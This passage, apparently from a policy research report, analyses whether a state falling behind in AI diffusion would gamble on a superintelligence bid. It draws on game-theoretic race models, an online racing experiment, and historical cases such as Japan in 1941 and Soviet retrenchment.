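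The right assumption for a superintelligence bid depends on where the danger comes from. If only a working superintelligence can escape control and do worldwide harm, a project too weak to build one is mostly a waste of money. If weaker systems can also do great harm, or if a laggard would release them in desperation, a bid can be dangerous even when it is unlikely to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja's concern about AI systems engineering their own successors fits the first assumption fairly well, because a project has to get quite far before that process can run on its own. A laggard's bid would still cost money and might provoke sabotage, so the willingness of hopeless states to race in this model is only weak evidence that real ones would.

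Technological uncertainty makes the laggard easier to restrain. Doubling the uncertainty, σ, with the same capability gap reduces the leader's chance of winning from 90 to 75 per cent. The laggard will then join a pause if C exceeds about 1.6, instead of 3.7. This is because the laggard has a better chance of winning without cutting corners, and the extra speed from cutting them matters less when luck plays a larger part.

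Even if both states pause in this model, one of them eventually wins, usually the leader. The laggard is therefore choosing between a reckless race and a slower, safer one that it will probably lose. It might find a ban under which nobody built superintelligence more appealing than a pause, provided that being second in other respects was tolerable.

### Does a worse catastrophe deter anyone?

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that in a race to deploy AGI, the size of the possible catastrophe may make no difference to whether a state holds back. Tan considers two identical states, so neither is behind at the start, but each fears coming second.

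The first state to deploy pays a cost I and gains a prize worth V if its system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer a loss of D. In a winner-takes-all race, the expected payoffs are

first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

Both lines include the expected catastrophe, so it cancels out when a state subtracts one from the other to decide whether it would rather be first. The state should deploy whenever V is above I/π, which Tan calls the pre-emption threshold. Deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above the higher survival threshold, (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where a state deploys even though the expected value is negative.

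Suppose the system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs each state 100. The pre-emption threshold is then 20 and the survival threshold is 120. If the prize is worth 60, the state that deploys expects to lose 30 and the other expects to lose 50, so each would rather deploy first. If a catastrophe costs 200 instead, the expected losses rise to 80 and 100, and each state still prefers to deploy first by the same margin of 20. The pre-emption threshold stays at 20 but the survival threshold rises to 220, so a worse catastrophe only widens the range of prizes for which a state deploys at an expected loss.

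Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, because its rival fears retaliation. Waiting is therefore worth about 0, and the harm from nuclear war lowers only the expected payoff of attacking. With the same numbers, a first strike would make sense only for a prize above 120, and a more destructive war would raise that threshold. In the AGI race, holding back does not protect a state from its rival's mistake.

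The cancellation depends on each state being sure that its rival will deploy if it does not. If the rival would deploy only with probability q, and otherwise nobody would, a state that waits faces only a fraction q of the expected catastrophe. Any doubt about the rival therefore makes the size of the catastrophe matter again. With the prize at 60 and the catastrophe at 100, a state should deploy only if q is above 60 per cent. With the catastrophe at 200, q has to be above 80 per cent. Tan justifies the assumption of certainty by saying the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is the default. That may be right for the last weeks before a deployment, but it is much less plausible for a laggard deciding whether to begin a bid for superintelligence while the leader is keeping to an agreement.

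The result is also weaker for a laggard that has to cut corners on safety. In Tan's model, a state that believes its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If the laggard knows its system is less safe, the same term becomes a reason not to deploy. Suppose its system has a 40 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 50 per cent. With the prize at 60, deploying first is still better by 4 if the catastrophe is set at 100, but worse by 6 if it is set at 200. A laggard that recognises its lower safety standards can thus be deterred by a catastrophe that would not deter two identical rivals, while one that wrongly believes its standards are higher will be more eager to deploy.

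Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find something similar to the suicide region among firms. In their model, when the market is large enough, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms raises the risk because a larger share goes into speed. This is a reason to doubt that the danger depends on hostility between governments, but the model concerns commercial competitors and leaves out a state's fear of domination.

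### Restraint as a problem of trust

Other theorists think fear of catastrophe can restrain rivals if each believes the other will hold back. As *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, whereas in a trust dilemma it would rather hold back if its rival does too, and races only if it fears that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman reason that a race maximises the danger of great-power war and loss of control, so the only rational course for states is mutual restraint.

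The same race can produce either game, depending on the stakes. Tan describes a model by three RAND researchers, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which states choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, exceeds the advantage of being first. The model behind the table above gives a similar result for evenly matched states. If C is below 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma, in which each pauses if it expects the other to and races if it does not. Above 8.9, each pauses even if its rival races.

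*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses these results to argue that self-interest can favour a moratorium. A moratorium becomes more likely as states grow more afraid of losing control, and also if the winner's advantage is smaller. Suppose that advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, so that the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of a safe win. A laggard facing a leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning would then join a pause if C exceeded about 2.3, down from 3.7. The paper also cites evidence that fear of loss of control is growing, including open letters by AI researchers, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. The polls are mostly American, and concern among researchers does not mean that a government that thinks it is losing would decide to pause. We learn little from this evidence about how much the particular laggard whose cooperation a moratorium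 would need fears loss of control.

If a state that is losing in AI diffusion trusts the leader not to build superintelligence, it no longer has to fear sudden defeat, but it still faces slow defeat in factories, markets and armed forces. It would hold back only if it preferred that prospect to the race, and Katzke and Futerman's case for mutual restraint depends on its holding back. This seems likely if the state shares their view of the danger, but less certain if it thinks the danger is exaggerated and its own decline is permanent.

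Trust also depends on what each side knows about the other, and knowing more does not always help. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, learning too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* similarly conjectures that states could keep a moratorium more easily if they were less sure who was ahead. A state that cannot tell how far behind it is may still hope to win safely.

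Tan expects the effects of reliable monitoring to change over time. Early on, a state that learns its rival is years from deployment can put safety first. Near the end, a laggard that learns its rival is about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. This "breakout" argument is the only place where Tan discusses a state that is behind, and it is informal and not part of the equations. Stafford and colleagues consider what might happen if rivals could no longer keep secrets. Espionage could help a capable laggard catch up and make it more careful, or it could make a hopeless laggard capable and therefore dangerous. A state with a temporary lead would also be tempted to use it quickly, before its rival copied its technology.

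### What people do when they fall behind

Models assume that players are rational and have certain preferences. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people actually play. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each acting as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further one. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, and tied players shared it.

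A winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Under the 60 per cent maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. One player's setback did not harm the other.

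The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that players who were generally more willing to take risks would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both groups, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices in the race. The researchers later added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, where players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

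The claim in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, which researchers do after seeing the data and which is more likely to turn up chance patterns. The analysis used a statistical model to predict each choice from the players' previous moves and the distance between them. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34 per cent, which was barely significant by the usual standard (p = 0.048). When the same model left out the player's first move, the effect was slightly smaller and not significant (p = 0.113).

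The effect also depended on what the player had just done. Among players who had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the estimates point weakly the other way, with those who were ahead choosing Unsafe more often. When Fernández Domingos and Han estimated a single effect of position for all players, being ahead again went with slightly more Unsafe play, but the effect was not statistically significant. It is therefore too strong to say that falling behind drives unsafe development. The rival's last move predicted a player's choice much more reliably than position did. Among players who were about level, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80 per cent higher after a round in which the player had chosen Safe and the rival Unsafe than after one in which both had chosen Safe.

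Fernández Domingos and Han caution that even these associations may not be causal, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race. A player usually falls behind because the rival has been playing Unsafe, so it is hard to tell whether the player is reacting to the gap or to the rival's choices.

The experiment offers little direct evidence about a government considering a superintelligence bid. Its participants were individuals with a few pounds at stake, and they had no reason to fear what an anonymous winner would do to them afterwards. Because only winners could suffer a setback, a player who stayed behind lost nothing by being reckless. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* makes a similar assumption, which is why a side that is hopelessly behind is willing to race in its model. The experiment therefore does not show whether such a side would hold back if its own failures were dangerous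 too. It also cannot test Tan's claim about shared catastrophe, because the players faced none.

Players often responded to recklessness with recklessness, but their general taste for risk did not matter as one might have expected. This gives some reason to pay attention to the leader's conduct as well as the size of its lead. If governments react similarly, a laggard that could live with a wide gap might still start a dangerous project after seeing the leader cut corners.

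## What have great powers done when they were falling behind?

Great powers have often fallen behind a rival, and their responses are better evidence than the choices of volunteers playing for a few pounds. Some started wars. Political scientists have several theories about why, and disagree about which state is the dangerous one. Other great powers gave up commitments they could no longer sustain and avoided war. None faced quite the same choice as a state losing the AI competition, because a war and an attempt to build superintelligence can go wrong in different ways.

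### Which state starts the war?

Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in *World Politics* (1958), holds that the danger of war comes from the state that is catching up. In this theory, the strongest state arranges international affairs to suit itself and its friends, and most other states either benefit or are too weak to object. A large country that industrialises later and dislikes these arrangements may grow strong enough to challenge them, and war is most likely when the two are nearly equal. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested this in *The War Ledger* (1980) on the leading powers between 1860 and 1975. They found no wars between the main contenders when one was clearly stronger, or when the two were level but neither was overtaking the other. When one was overtaking the other, they went to war about half the time.

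On this view, a laggard that keeps falling further behind poses relatively little danger, because it has little hope of winning. Organski and Kugler also found that countries that lost major wars typically returned within 15 to 20 years to the level of power that their earlier growth would have predicted, so second place need not be permanent. However, West Germany and Japan, the best-known examples, recovered with help from the state that had beaten them.

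Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the state that starts a major war is usually a dominant military power that expects a steep and irreversible decline. A rising state has every reason to wait, because its position will improve. When there are several great powers, the declining state needs to be clearly superior to attack, because the others may join forces against it, but when there are only two, an equal or even slightly weaker state may attack. Copeland thinks a state is most dangerous if it has a strong army but a weaker economy and fewer people and resources than its rival, because it can see that its military lead will not last. Germany in 1914 is one of his main examples. Rendall and colleagues cite Copeland for their claim that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have historically resorted to preventive war.

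Hal Brands and Michael Beckley are more worried about countries whose rise has stalled. In *Danger Zone* (2022), they describe powers that grew quickly for decades, came to expect further gains, and then ran into slower growth and hostile neighbours. Such a power is strong enough to try to change its position and has begun to doubt that its position will improve if it waits. Brands and Beckley cite imperial Germany and imperial Japan as examples, and they argue that China is now entering the same phase.

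If these theories applied to AI, they would point to different states. The table also includes the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot bind itself in advance not to exploit its future strength.

| Theory | State most likely to start a war | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power transition | A dissatisfied challenger near parity | A laggard that is closing the gap |
| Copeland's theory | A strong power that expects a steep decline | A state at or near the frontier that is losing in diffusion |
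| Commitment problem | Any state that expects a large, fast loss of power | A laggard that expects its rival to make a sudden leap |
| Peaked powers | A former riser whose growth has slowed | A state that caught up quickly and then stalled |

The theories contradict each other most clearly about how a widening gap affects the weaker side. Organski would expect it to calm that side, whereas Copeland would expect it to alarm any state that still had the means to act. Historical cases don't easily settle this, because theorists classify the same state differently. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states, which the standard commitment models would expect to keep the peace. In Brands and Beckley's view, Japan had already peaked. Both descriptions are defensible, because a country can rise for 50 years and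 still expect to be weaker next year.

### Why waiting can be worse than fighting

War is destructive, so two rational states should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they may fail even when they agree on who is stronger and know exactly what the other wants. The rising state can offer generous terms today, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to honour them. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" when its rival has grown stronger, and it need not fear that the rival will attack it later. This fits a state lagging in AI diffusion well, because the leader could drive a harder bargain in every dispute over trade or territory even if it never threatened to invade.

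Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how large the shift in power has to be. Let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and d the share of the prize that a war would destroy. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state prefers to fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d

Suppose the declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today but will have only a 30 per cent chance next year, and war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize. Fighting now is worth 0.60 × 0.80, or 48 per cent of the prize. Next year the rival could expect 0.70 × 0.80, or 56 per cent, from a war, so it would accept no less in a settlement. That would leave the declining state at most 44 per cent, so it fights now. Both states would do better by sharing the prize equally, but the rival cannot commit to that.

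This condition cannot hold if war would destroy half the prize or more, because Δ cannot exceed 1. This helps explain why nuclear weapons make preventive war so unattractive.

The speed of the shift matters too. If the states in the example discount the future by 5 per cent a year, a sudden shift of 30 percentage points still makes war worthwhile, but the same shift spread evenly over ten years does not. When the shift is gradual, the rising state can concede so much while it is still weak that its rival does better by accepting than by fighting. A settlement should therefore be possible if the gap in AI diffusion widens slowly, but it might not be if AI sharply accelerates technological progress and the gap opens within a year or two.

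Germany in 1914 is the usual example. Fearon writes that German leaders were willing to run serious risks partly because Russian military power was growing so fast. Russia could not credibly promise to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. But he notes that German leaders seem to have hoped Russia would let Austria-Hungary have its way against Serbia, and he doubts that preventive logic alone caused the war. The historian Philip Zelikow reaches a similar view in *Decline or Renewal?* (2019). He quotes the diary of an aide to the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, which records a gloomy conversation on 7 July 1914 about Russia's growing strength and Austria's weakness. Zelikow thinks Bethmann was trying to bolster an ally at that point and had no plan for a preventive war. If so, fear of decline made Germany more reckless in a crisis but did not lead it to choose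 war deliberately.

### How a bid differs from a war

These theories explain why a state attacks its rival. A bid for superintelligence is a domestic project, and its failure may harm everyone, but the reasons to act are much the same. A laggard may expect a worse peace later, see its chance of success shrinking, and doubt any promise the leader makes. The leader would also suffer if the laggard lost control of a superintelligence, so it has a reason to offer terms, just as a rising state has a reason to avoid war.

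The losses are less alike. A state that starts a war will have to fight it, whereas a state that bids for superintelligence only risks a catastrophe. A nuclear war would almost certainly destroy too much to be worthwhile under Powell's condition, but a bid with a 20 per cent risk of losing control might still look worthwhile to a government that expected little from second place. Nuclear weapons may therefore deter a laggard from attacking but not from making a bid, though its rivals might threaten to sabotage the project.

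A bid for superintelligence is also easier to start and to abandon than a war. Once Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor, it could not go back to negotiating over oil. A government can fund a laboratory quietly, see how the research goes and cancel it later. This makes the first step less frightening, and so perhaps more likely, but it also gives the government more chances to stop. However, a state that is losing a war can surrender and survive, as Japan did in 1945, while surrender might not be possible once a superintelligence had escaped control.

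A bid for superintelligence also requires a different kind of strength from a war. In Copeland's theory, a declining power attacks while its army is still superior. For a superintelligence bid, a state needs laboratories close to the frontier, and the size of its army hardly matters. The equivalent of Copeland's militarily strong but economically weak state is therefore one with excellent researchers and slow adoption of AI. This state also had the most reason to gamble in the earlier comparison of a bid with second place. Power transition theory applies less well to AI, because near parity matters in it mainly as a condition for winning a war.

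### Japan chooses war, 1941

By the summer of 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years, and it bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and American officials turned the freeze into a full oil embargo, which can be compared to today's export controls on chips. Britain also cut off trade, as did the Dutch authorities, who controlled the East Indies oilfields.

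Japan's leaders could now calculate when their oil would run out. At the end of July Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told Emperor Hirohito that the country had enough for two years, or a year and a half if it went to war. In October he complained that the navy was burning 400 tons an hour. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the government's planning board, gave fuller figures to an imperial conference on 5 November. He said Japan had 8.4 million kilolitres in stock, or about 53 million barrels, and would use 5.2 million kilolitres in the first year of a war. Nobutaka Ike later translated the conference record, along with others, in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967).

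Suzuki assumed that Japan would capture the East Indies and gradually restart oil production there. After setting aside a minimum reserve, Japan would have 2.55 million kilolitres left at the end of the first year, 150,000 at the end of the second and 700,000 at the end of the third. Even on his assumptions, the low point amounted to about 11 days' supply. Japan's navy had about 70 per cent of the American fleet's strength in late 1941, but it expected the huge American shipbuilding programme to reduce that to about half by 1943 and 30 per cent by 1944.

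Japan's leaders were not confident of winning. In 1940 Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, told the prime minister that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. In July 1941 Hirohito asked Nagano whether Japan could win a victory as great as the one over the Russian fleet in 1905, and Nagano replied that he was not sure it could win at all. In September Nagano compared Japan to a gravely ill patient whose only hope was a dangerous operation. General Hideki Tojo, then army minister, told the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, that a man sometimes has to jump with his eyes closed from the terrace of Kiyomizu, a temple in Kyoto built above a steep drop.

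Japan had gambled before, on somewhat better odds. Fearon recounts that when its leaders decided to fight Russia in February 1904, the chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Russian leaders refused to compromise, partly because they thought they would almost certainly win. Japan's victory gave its leaders in 1941 a precedent for beating a much larger power by attacking first. But Russia had been fighting far from its main centres and eventually made peace, while the United States had an economy about five times the size of Japan's and no need to settle.

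Some ministers argued for waiting. On 1 November the finance minister, Okinori Kaya, asked whether the United States would attack if Japan held on, and doubted that it would. Nagano answered that the future was uncertain and that the enemy would be much stronger in three years. Four days later Tojo, by then prime minister, warned the imperial conference that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within a few years if it did nothing. The government explicitly considered accepting second place and rejected it, mainly because it expected Japan's position to worsen over the next two or three years.

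A settlement was also possible, but the United States wanted Japan to leave China. Tojo thought that withdrawal would throw away four years of sacrifice and endanger Japanese rule in Manchuria and Korea. Loss aversion and the army's stake in its own war no doubt made this harder to accept. But Japan also had a rational reason to refuse, since any concession would have weakened it in the next dispute. Even if the Americans had resumed oil sales, they could have stopped them again whenever they wanted something else. Fearon describes the same problem in Finland in 1939, when the Finns refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands because they did not trust him to stop there. On 26 November 1941 the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, repeated the demand for withdrawal from China and Indochina, and the Japanese government decided on war five days later.

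The decision by Japan's leaders to go to war implies an upper limit on how much they valued second place, though no record gives the value itself. Suppose a negotiated peace that left Japan its conquests is worth 1 and total defeat is worth 0. Because losing a war is rarely harmless, going to war made sense only if the chance of success was greater than A, the value of second place. If the leaders thought that chance was about one in five, which seems a fair reading of their doubts, they must have valued second place at less than 0.20.

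Japan's leaders were probably far too pessimistic about how well their country could live in second place. The war killed about three million Japanese and ended in occupation and the loss of the whole empire. Within a generation Japan was among the world's richest countries, with no colonies and almost no oil of its own. Tojo could not have expected this in 1941, since the recovery depended on American protection and open trade that nobody was then offering. But the outcome suggests that a government facing a calculable deadline can make this mistake.

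Japan's choice fits the commitment problem and the idea of a peaked power quite well. It fits power transition theory poorly, because Japan was far from parity. It is also hard to reconcile with Copeland's claim that a state needs military superiority to attack when several great powers could join against it.

### The Soviet Union gives way, with one exception

The Soviet Union from the 1970s is the closest historical case to a state that lags in diffusion. It had first-rate mathematicians and weapons designers, but the rest of the economy was slow to use what they knew. In the late 1960s officials decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers instead of backing Soviet designs. This let them use a large stock of software but tied them to a machine IBM had announced years earlier. By the end of the 1980s, according to the political scientist Joseph Nye, the Soviet Union had 50,000 personal computers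 and the United States had 30 million.

In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that American children played with computers, while the Soviet defence ministry did not have one in every office. He said the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution, and he wondered whether that would be possible without a political one.

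According to a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB tracked Soviet decline with a computer model that expressed the country's power as a percentage of America's. Its analysts considered the Soviet Union reasonably safe at 60 per cent. By 1984 the score had fallen to about 45. One source told American intelligence that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks if the score fell below 40. No attack came, and it is hard to know how seriously the Politburo took the model. But the report suggests that some officials imagined a point at which being behind would become intolerable.

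The Soviet Union took one great technological risk in secret. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons. Over the next two years it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that served a greatly expanded weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, smallpox and antibiotic-resistant strains of plague.

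The Soviet biological weapons program resembles a superintelligence bid more closely than a war does. It was a domestic project that broke an agreement to hold back, and its accidents could kill the state's own citizens or spread abroad. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Anthrax seldom passes from person to person, so the outbreak ended there, but escaped smallpox might have reached other continents.

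It is less clear that weakness drove the Soviet Union to take this risk. When the programme expanded in the early 1970s, the country had reached rough nuclear parity with the United States, and many of its leaders thought history was going their way. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, attributes the expansion partly to scientists seeking support. Soviet biology had fallen behind after the state suppressed genetics for decades, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov won over the leadership by presenting modern molecular biology as a source of new weapons. Many officials also suspected that the Americans had a secret programme. A lag in one science therefore helped to start the gamble, but the country as a whole was far from desperate.

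When Soviet leaders did come to see their overall position as weak, they mostly retreated. Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985 and agreed in 1987 to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles. In December 1988 he promised to cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks. He withdrew the army from Afghanistan, let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, and accepted a reunified Germany within NATO. Soviet scientists such as Yevgeny Velikhov recommended responding to President Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield with cheap countermeasures, which would preserve the Soviet deterrent without matching the American technology.

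Powell describes how this might have ended in war instead. A state that has to arm indefinitely to deter its rival may eventually prefer to fight and remove the threat. Western estimates often put Soviet military spending, much of it for deterrence, at 15 per cent or more of national output. But any plausible war with the United States would have been worse than continuing to spend that much. Gorbachev could also save money by easing the rivalry, since he did not believe the West would attack a country with tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

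Scholars disagree about how much decline explains Soviet retrenchment under Gorbachev. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that economic trouble gave Soviet leaders strong reasons to retrench. Robert English replied in 2002 that the ideas of Gorbachev and his advisers mattered more, and that other leaders facing the same economic trouble might not have retrenched. The coup attempt of August 1991 gives his view some support, because the hardliners behind it had seen much of the same evidence as Gorbachev. If English is right, the Soviet case is weaker evidence that other states would retrench when they fall behind.

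The retreat avoided war, but the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, a much worse outcome for its rulers than Gorbachev had expected. While he was cutting tanks and missiles, the biological weapons programme continued in secret. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged it only in 1992.

The table compares the three decisions. The values of second place are rough judgements based on what leaders said and did, on a scale from 0 (catastrophe) to 1 (complete success).

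| Decision | Value of second place to the leaders | Odds as they saw them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan attacks, 1941 | Below 0.2 | Good for up to a year, doubtful afterwards | Total defeat |
| Soviet biological programme, from the early 1970s | About 0.7 | No known estimate | No decisive advantage; a fatal leak |
| Soviet retrenchment, 1985–91 | 0.6 or more | Very poor if the arms competition continued | Peace, then dissolution |

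### How often do declining powers gamble?

Great powers in decline gamble less often than famous wars suggest. In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) examined 18 cases of acute relative decline since 1870 and found that great powers often retrenched, meaning they cut their commitments to fit their means. They counted a decline when a great power lost a place in the ranking by economic output and did not regain it for at least five years. The Belfer Center policy brief *Resurrecting Retrenchment* gives their main figures.

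The declining power retrenched in 11 to 15 of the 18 cases, depending on how one classifies the doubtful ones. War broke out near the change in rank in only one to four cases. Declining powers were 26 per cent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state, and much less likely to escalate one. Over five years their military spending grew by 2.2 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent for powers that were not declining. States in steep decline also signed about twice as many new alliance agreements as the average great power. In the University of Notre Dame interview *Joseph Parent on what happens when great powers decline*, Parent calls decline "one of the biggest causes of peace", because states knew that any fight they started would end badly.

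There is also weak evidence that retrenching helps states recover. Six of the 15 states that retrenched later regained their rank and none of the others did, but by that count there were only three others. If every declining state had a 40 per cent chance of recovery whatever it did, all three would fail to recover about 22 per cent of the time.

According to the Belfer Center brief, the faster a state fell, the more drastically it retrenched and the more it avoided disputes. This is the hardest finding to reconcile with Powell's model, in which large, rapid shifts lead to war. The two results may describe different moments. MacDonald and Parent's cases begin after a state has lost its place, when it may be too weak to gamble, while Powell's model concerns a state that is still strong and can see the loss coming. A preventive war should therefore happen before MacDonald and Parent would date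 the decline, and if the war succeeds, the decline may never appear in their data.

Zelikow raises a version of this problem in his review of MacDonald and Parent's later book, *Twilight of the Titans* (2018). He points out that they measure only economic rank, and so leave out Germany's fear of decline before 1914. He traces the complaint about measurement partly to Kyle Haynes's contribution to *Decline and Retrenchment* (Thompson, Haynes and colleagues, 2012), an earlier debate about the original study. MacDonald and Parent reply that economic output is objective, while other measures do not work across countries and periods.

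The book covers 16 cases, down from 18, and does not include the United States or China among the declining powers. Zelikow finds this odd, since China went through the Great Leap Forward, in which tens of millions starved. He notes that China became more aggressive during that disaster, completing its break with Moscow and attacking India, but that after the Cultural Revolution it retrenched and sought better relations with the United States. He would prefer a list of the occasions when a country's leaders believed it was declining, but he expects that a list three times as long would still support the book's main argument.

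The figures also combine different kinds of state. Defense One (2018) notes that the declining state was the dominant power of its time in some of the 16 cases and a mid-level state in others, so the average may be a poor guide to what a superpower would do. The rival's identity may matter too. The United States was one of the states that overtook Britain, and British leaders found its dominance much easier to accept than Germany's. If the United States or China lost the AI competition to the other, its government would probably feel much more enmity towards the winner than Britain felt towards the United States.

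Successful retrenchment can also create a new danger. After losing to Japan in 1905 and suffering a revolution at home, Russia gave up its ambitions in East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and rebuilt its economy. Zelikow considers this recovery remarkable, but it frightened Germany and made Russian leaders more willing to stand firm in 1914. A state that accepted second place in AI and then caught up quickly could similarly alarm the leading state.

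### What separated the gamblers from the rest?

Japan in 1941 and the Soviet Union in the 1980s both faced a richer rival whose lead was growing. They differed most in how secure they would be if they gave way. Gorbachev had a nuclear arsenal that would protect the country however far its economy fell behind, which made a weaker position easier to accept. Without oil, Japan's fleet would eventually stop moving, and its leaders expected to be unable to resist any later American demand.

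Timing also pushed Japan towards war. Its leaders could calculate roughly when the oil would run out and when the American fleet would become too strong, so each month of negotiation made an attack less promising. The Soviet lag in computing was serious but had no such deadline, so Soviet leaders could respond over several years and change course if the first reforms failed. This fits the distinction between sudden and gradual shifts in Powell's model. The comparison is limited evidence, however, because it involves only two countries, and their leaders differed as much as their circumstances did.

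A state that is falling behind also needs the means to gamble. Japan had a strong navy in 1941 and expected its relative strength to decline within two years. Many of the states in MacDonald and Parent's data had probably lost their chance to gamble by the time they retrenched. A state without AI laboratories near the frontier would also be more likely to retrench, because it would have little choice.

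The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can gamble and retrench at the same time. The Soviet Union publicly gave up territory and weapons while secretly continuing the programme, which it had begun when it felt fairly secure. Leaders may see war as an extreme measure, but a research programme can start as a precaution and grow under officials and scientists who benefit from it. A state might therefore end up pursuing superintelligence without ever deciding that second place was intolerable.

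The nuclear deterrent that let Gorbachev accept retreat may not last in a world of advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. They also report Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence. A nuclear-armed state that agreed with Fearon could accept being overtaken, but one that expected to lose its deterrent within a few years would have limited time to act, and its position would be more like Japan's.

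## Could the side that is behind make such a bid, and who is behind today?

Japan could gamble in 1941 because it had built its fleet before its oil ran short. A superintelligence bid needs advanced chips, electricity, money, and researchers who know how to train frontier models. A state that is losing the economic competition tends to run short of these. If its firms are slow to adopt AI, they pay the country's AI companies less, and those companies can buy fewer chips. Researchers leave for places with better pay and more computing power. Falling behind in diffusion can therefore make a government want a bid more while making it less able to carry one out.

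A state that falls behind in AI diffusion probably loses the means to bid for superintelligence more slowly than it gains the motive. Datacentres that companies built in good years keep running for several more, and researchers do not all leave at once. The state may therefore have a window of opportunity in which a bid is more likely to succeed than it would be later.

A country's laboratories can also stay near the frontier without much commercial success if investors are patient. The Beijing company Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. Yet in June 2026 Z.ai released a model that CAISI judged about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier. By July investors valued the company at $65 billion.

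A government could fund the bid in place of investors. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after a war that had wrecked much of its economy. But money alone would not be enough to build superintelligence. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it is not allowed to sell them to China.

### Four positions in the competition

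A state can be ahead or behind in diffusion, and ahead or behind at the frontier. The table groups states close to the frontier with those that lead it, because being slightly behind is very different from being far behind.

| | Ahead or close behind at the frontier | Far behind at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead in diffusion | A bid is feasible but puts a good position at risk. The main motive would be fear that a rival will succeed first. | A bid would probably fail, and the state has little need of one. It can buy or copy foreign models. |
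| Behind in diffusion | A bid is feasible and may look better than second place. | The state may badly want a bid, but it would probably fail unless the state stole a model or had an ally's help. |

Singapore, for example, adopts technology quickly but is far from the frontier. Russia is behind in both adoption and frontier development. Many organisations would like to build very capable AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, but few of these programmes could have paid for a frontier model.

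The dangerous case is a state that can build frontier AI but is losing in diffusion, because it has both a motive to bid for superintelligence and a fair chance of success. It might look fairly strong from outside, with famous laboratories and impressive models.

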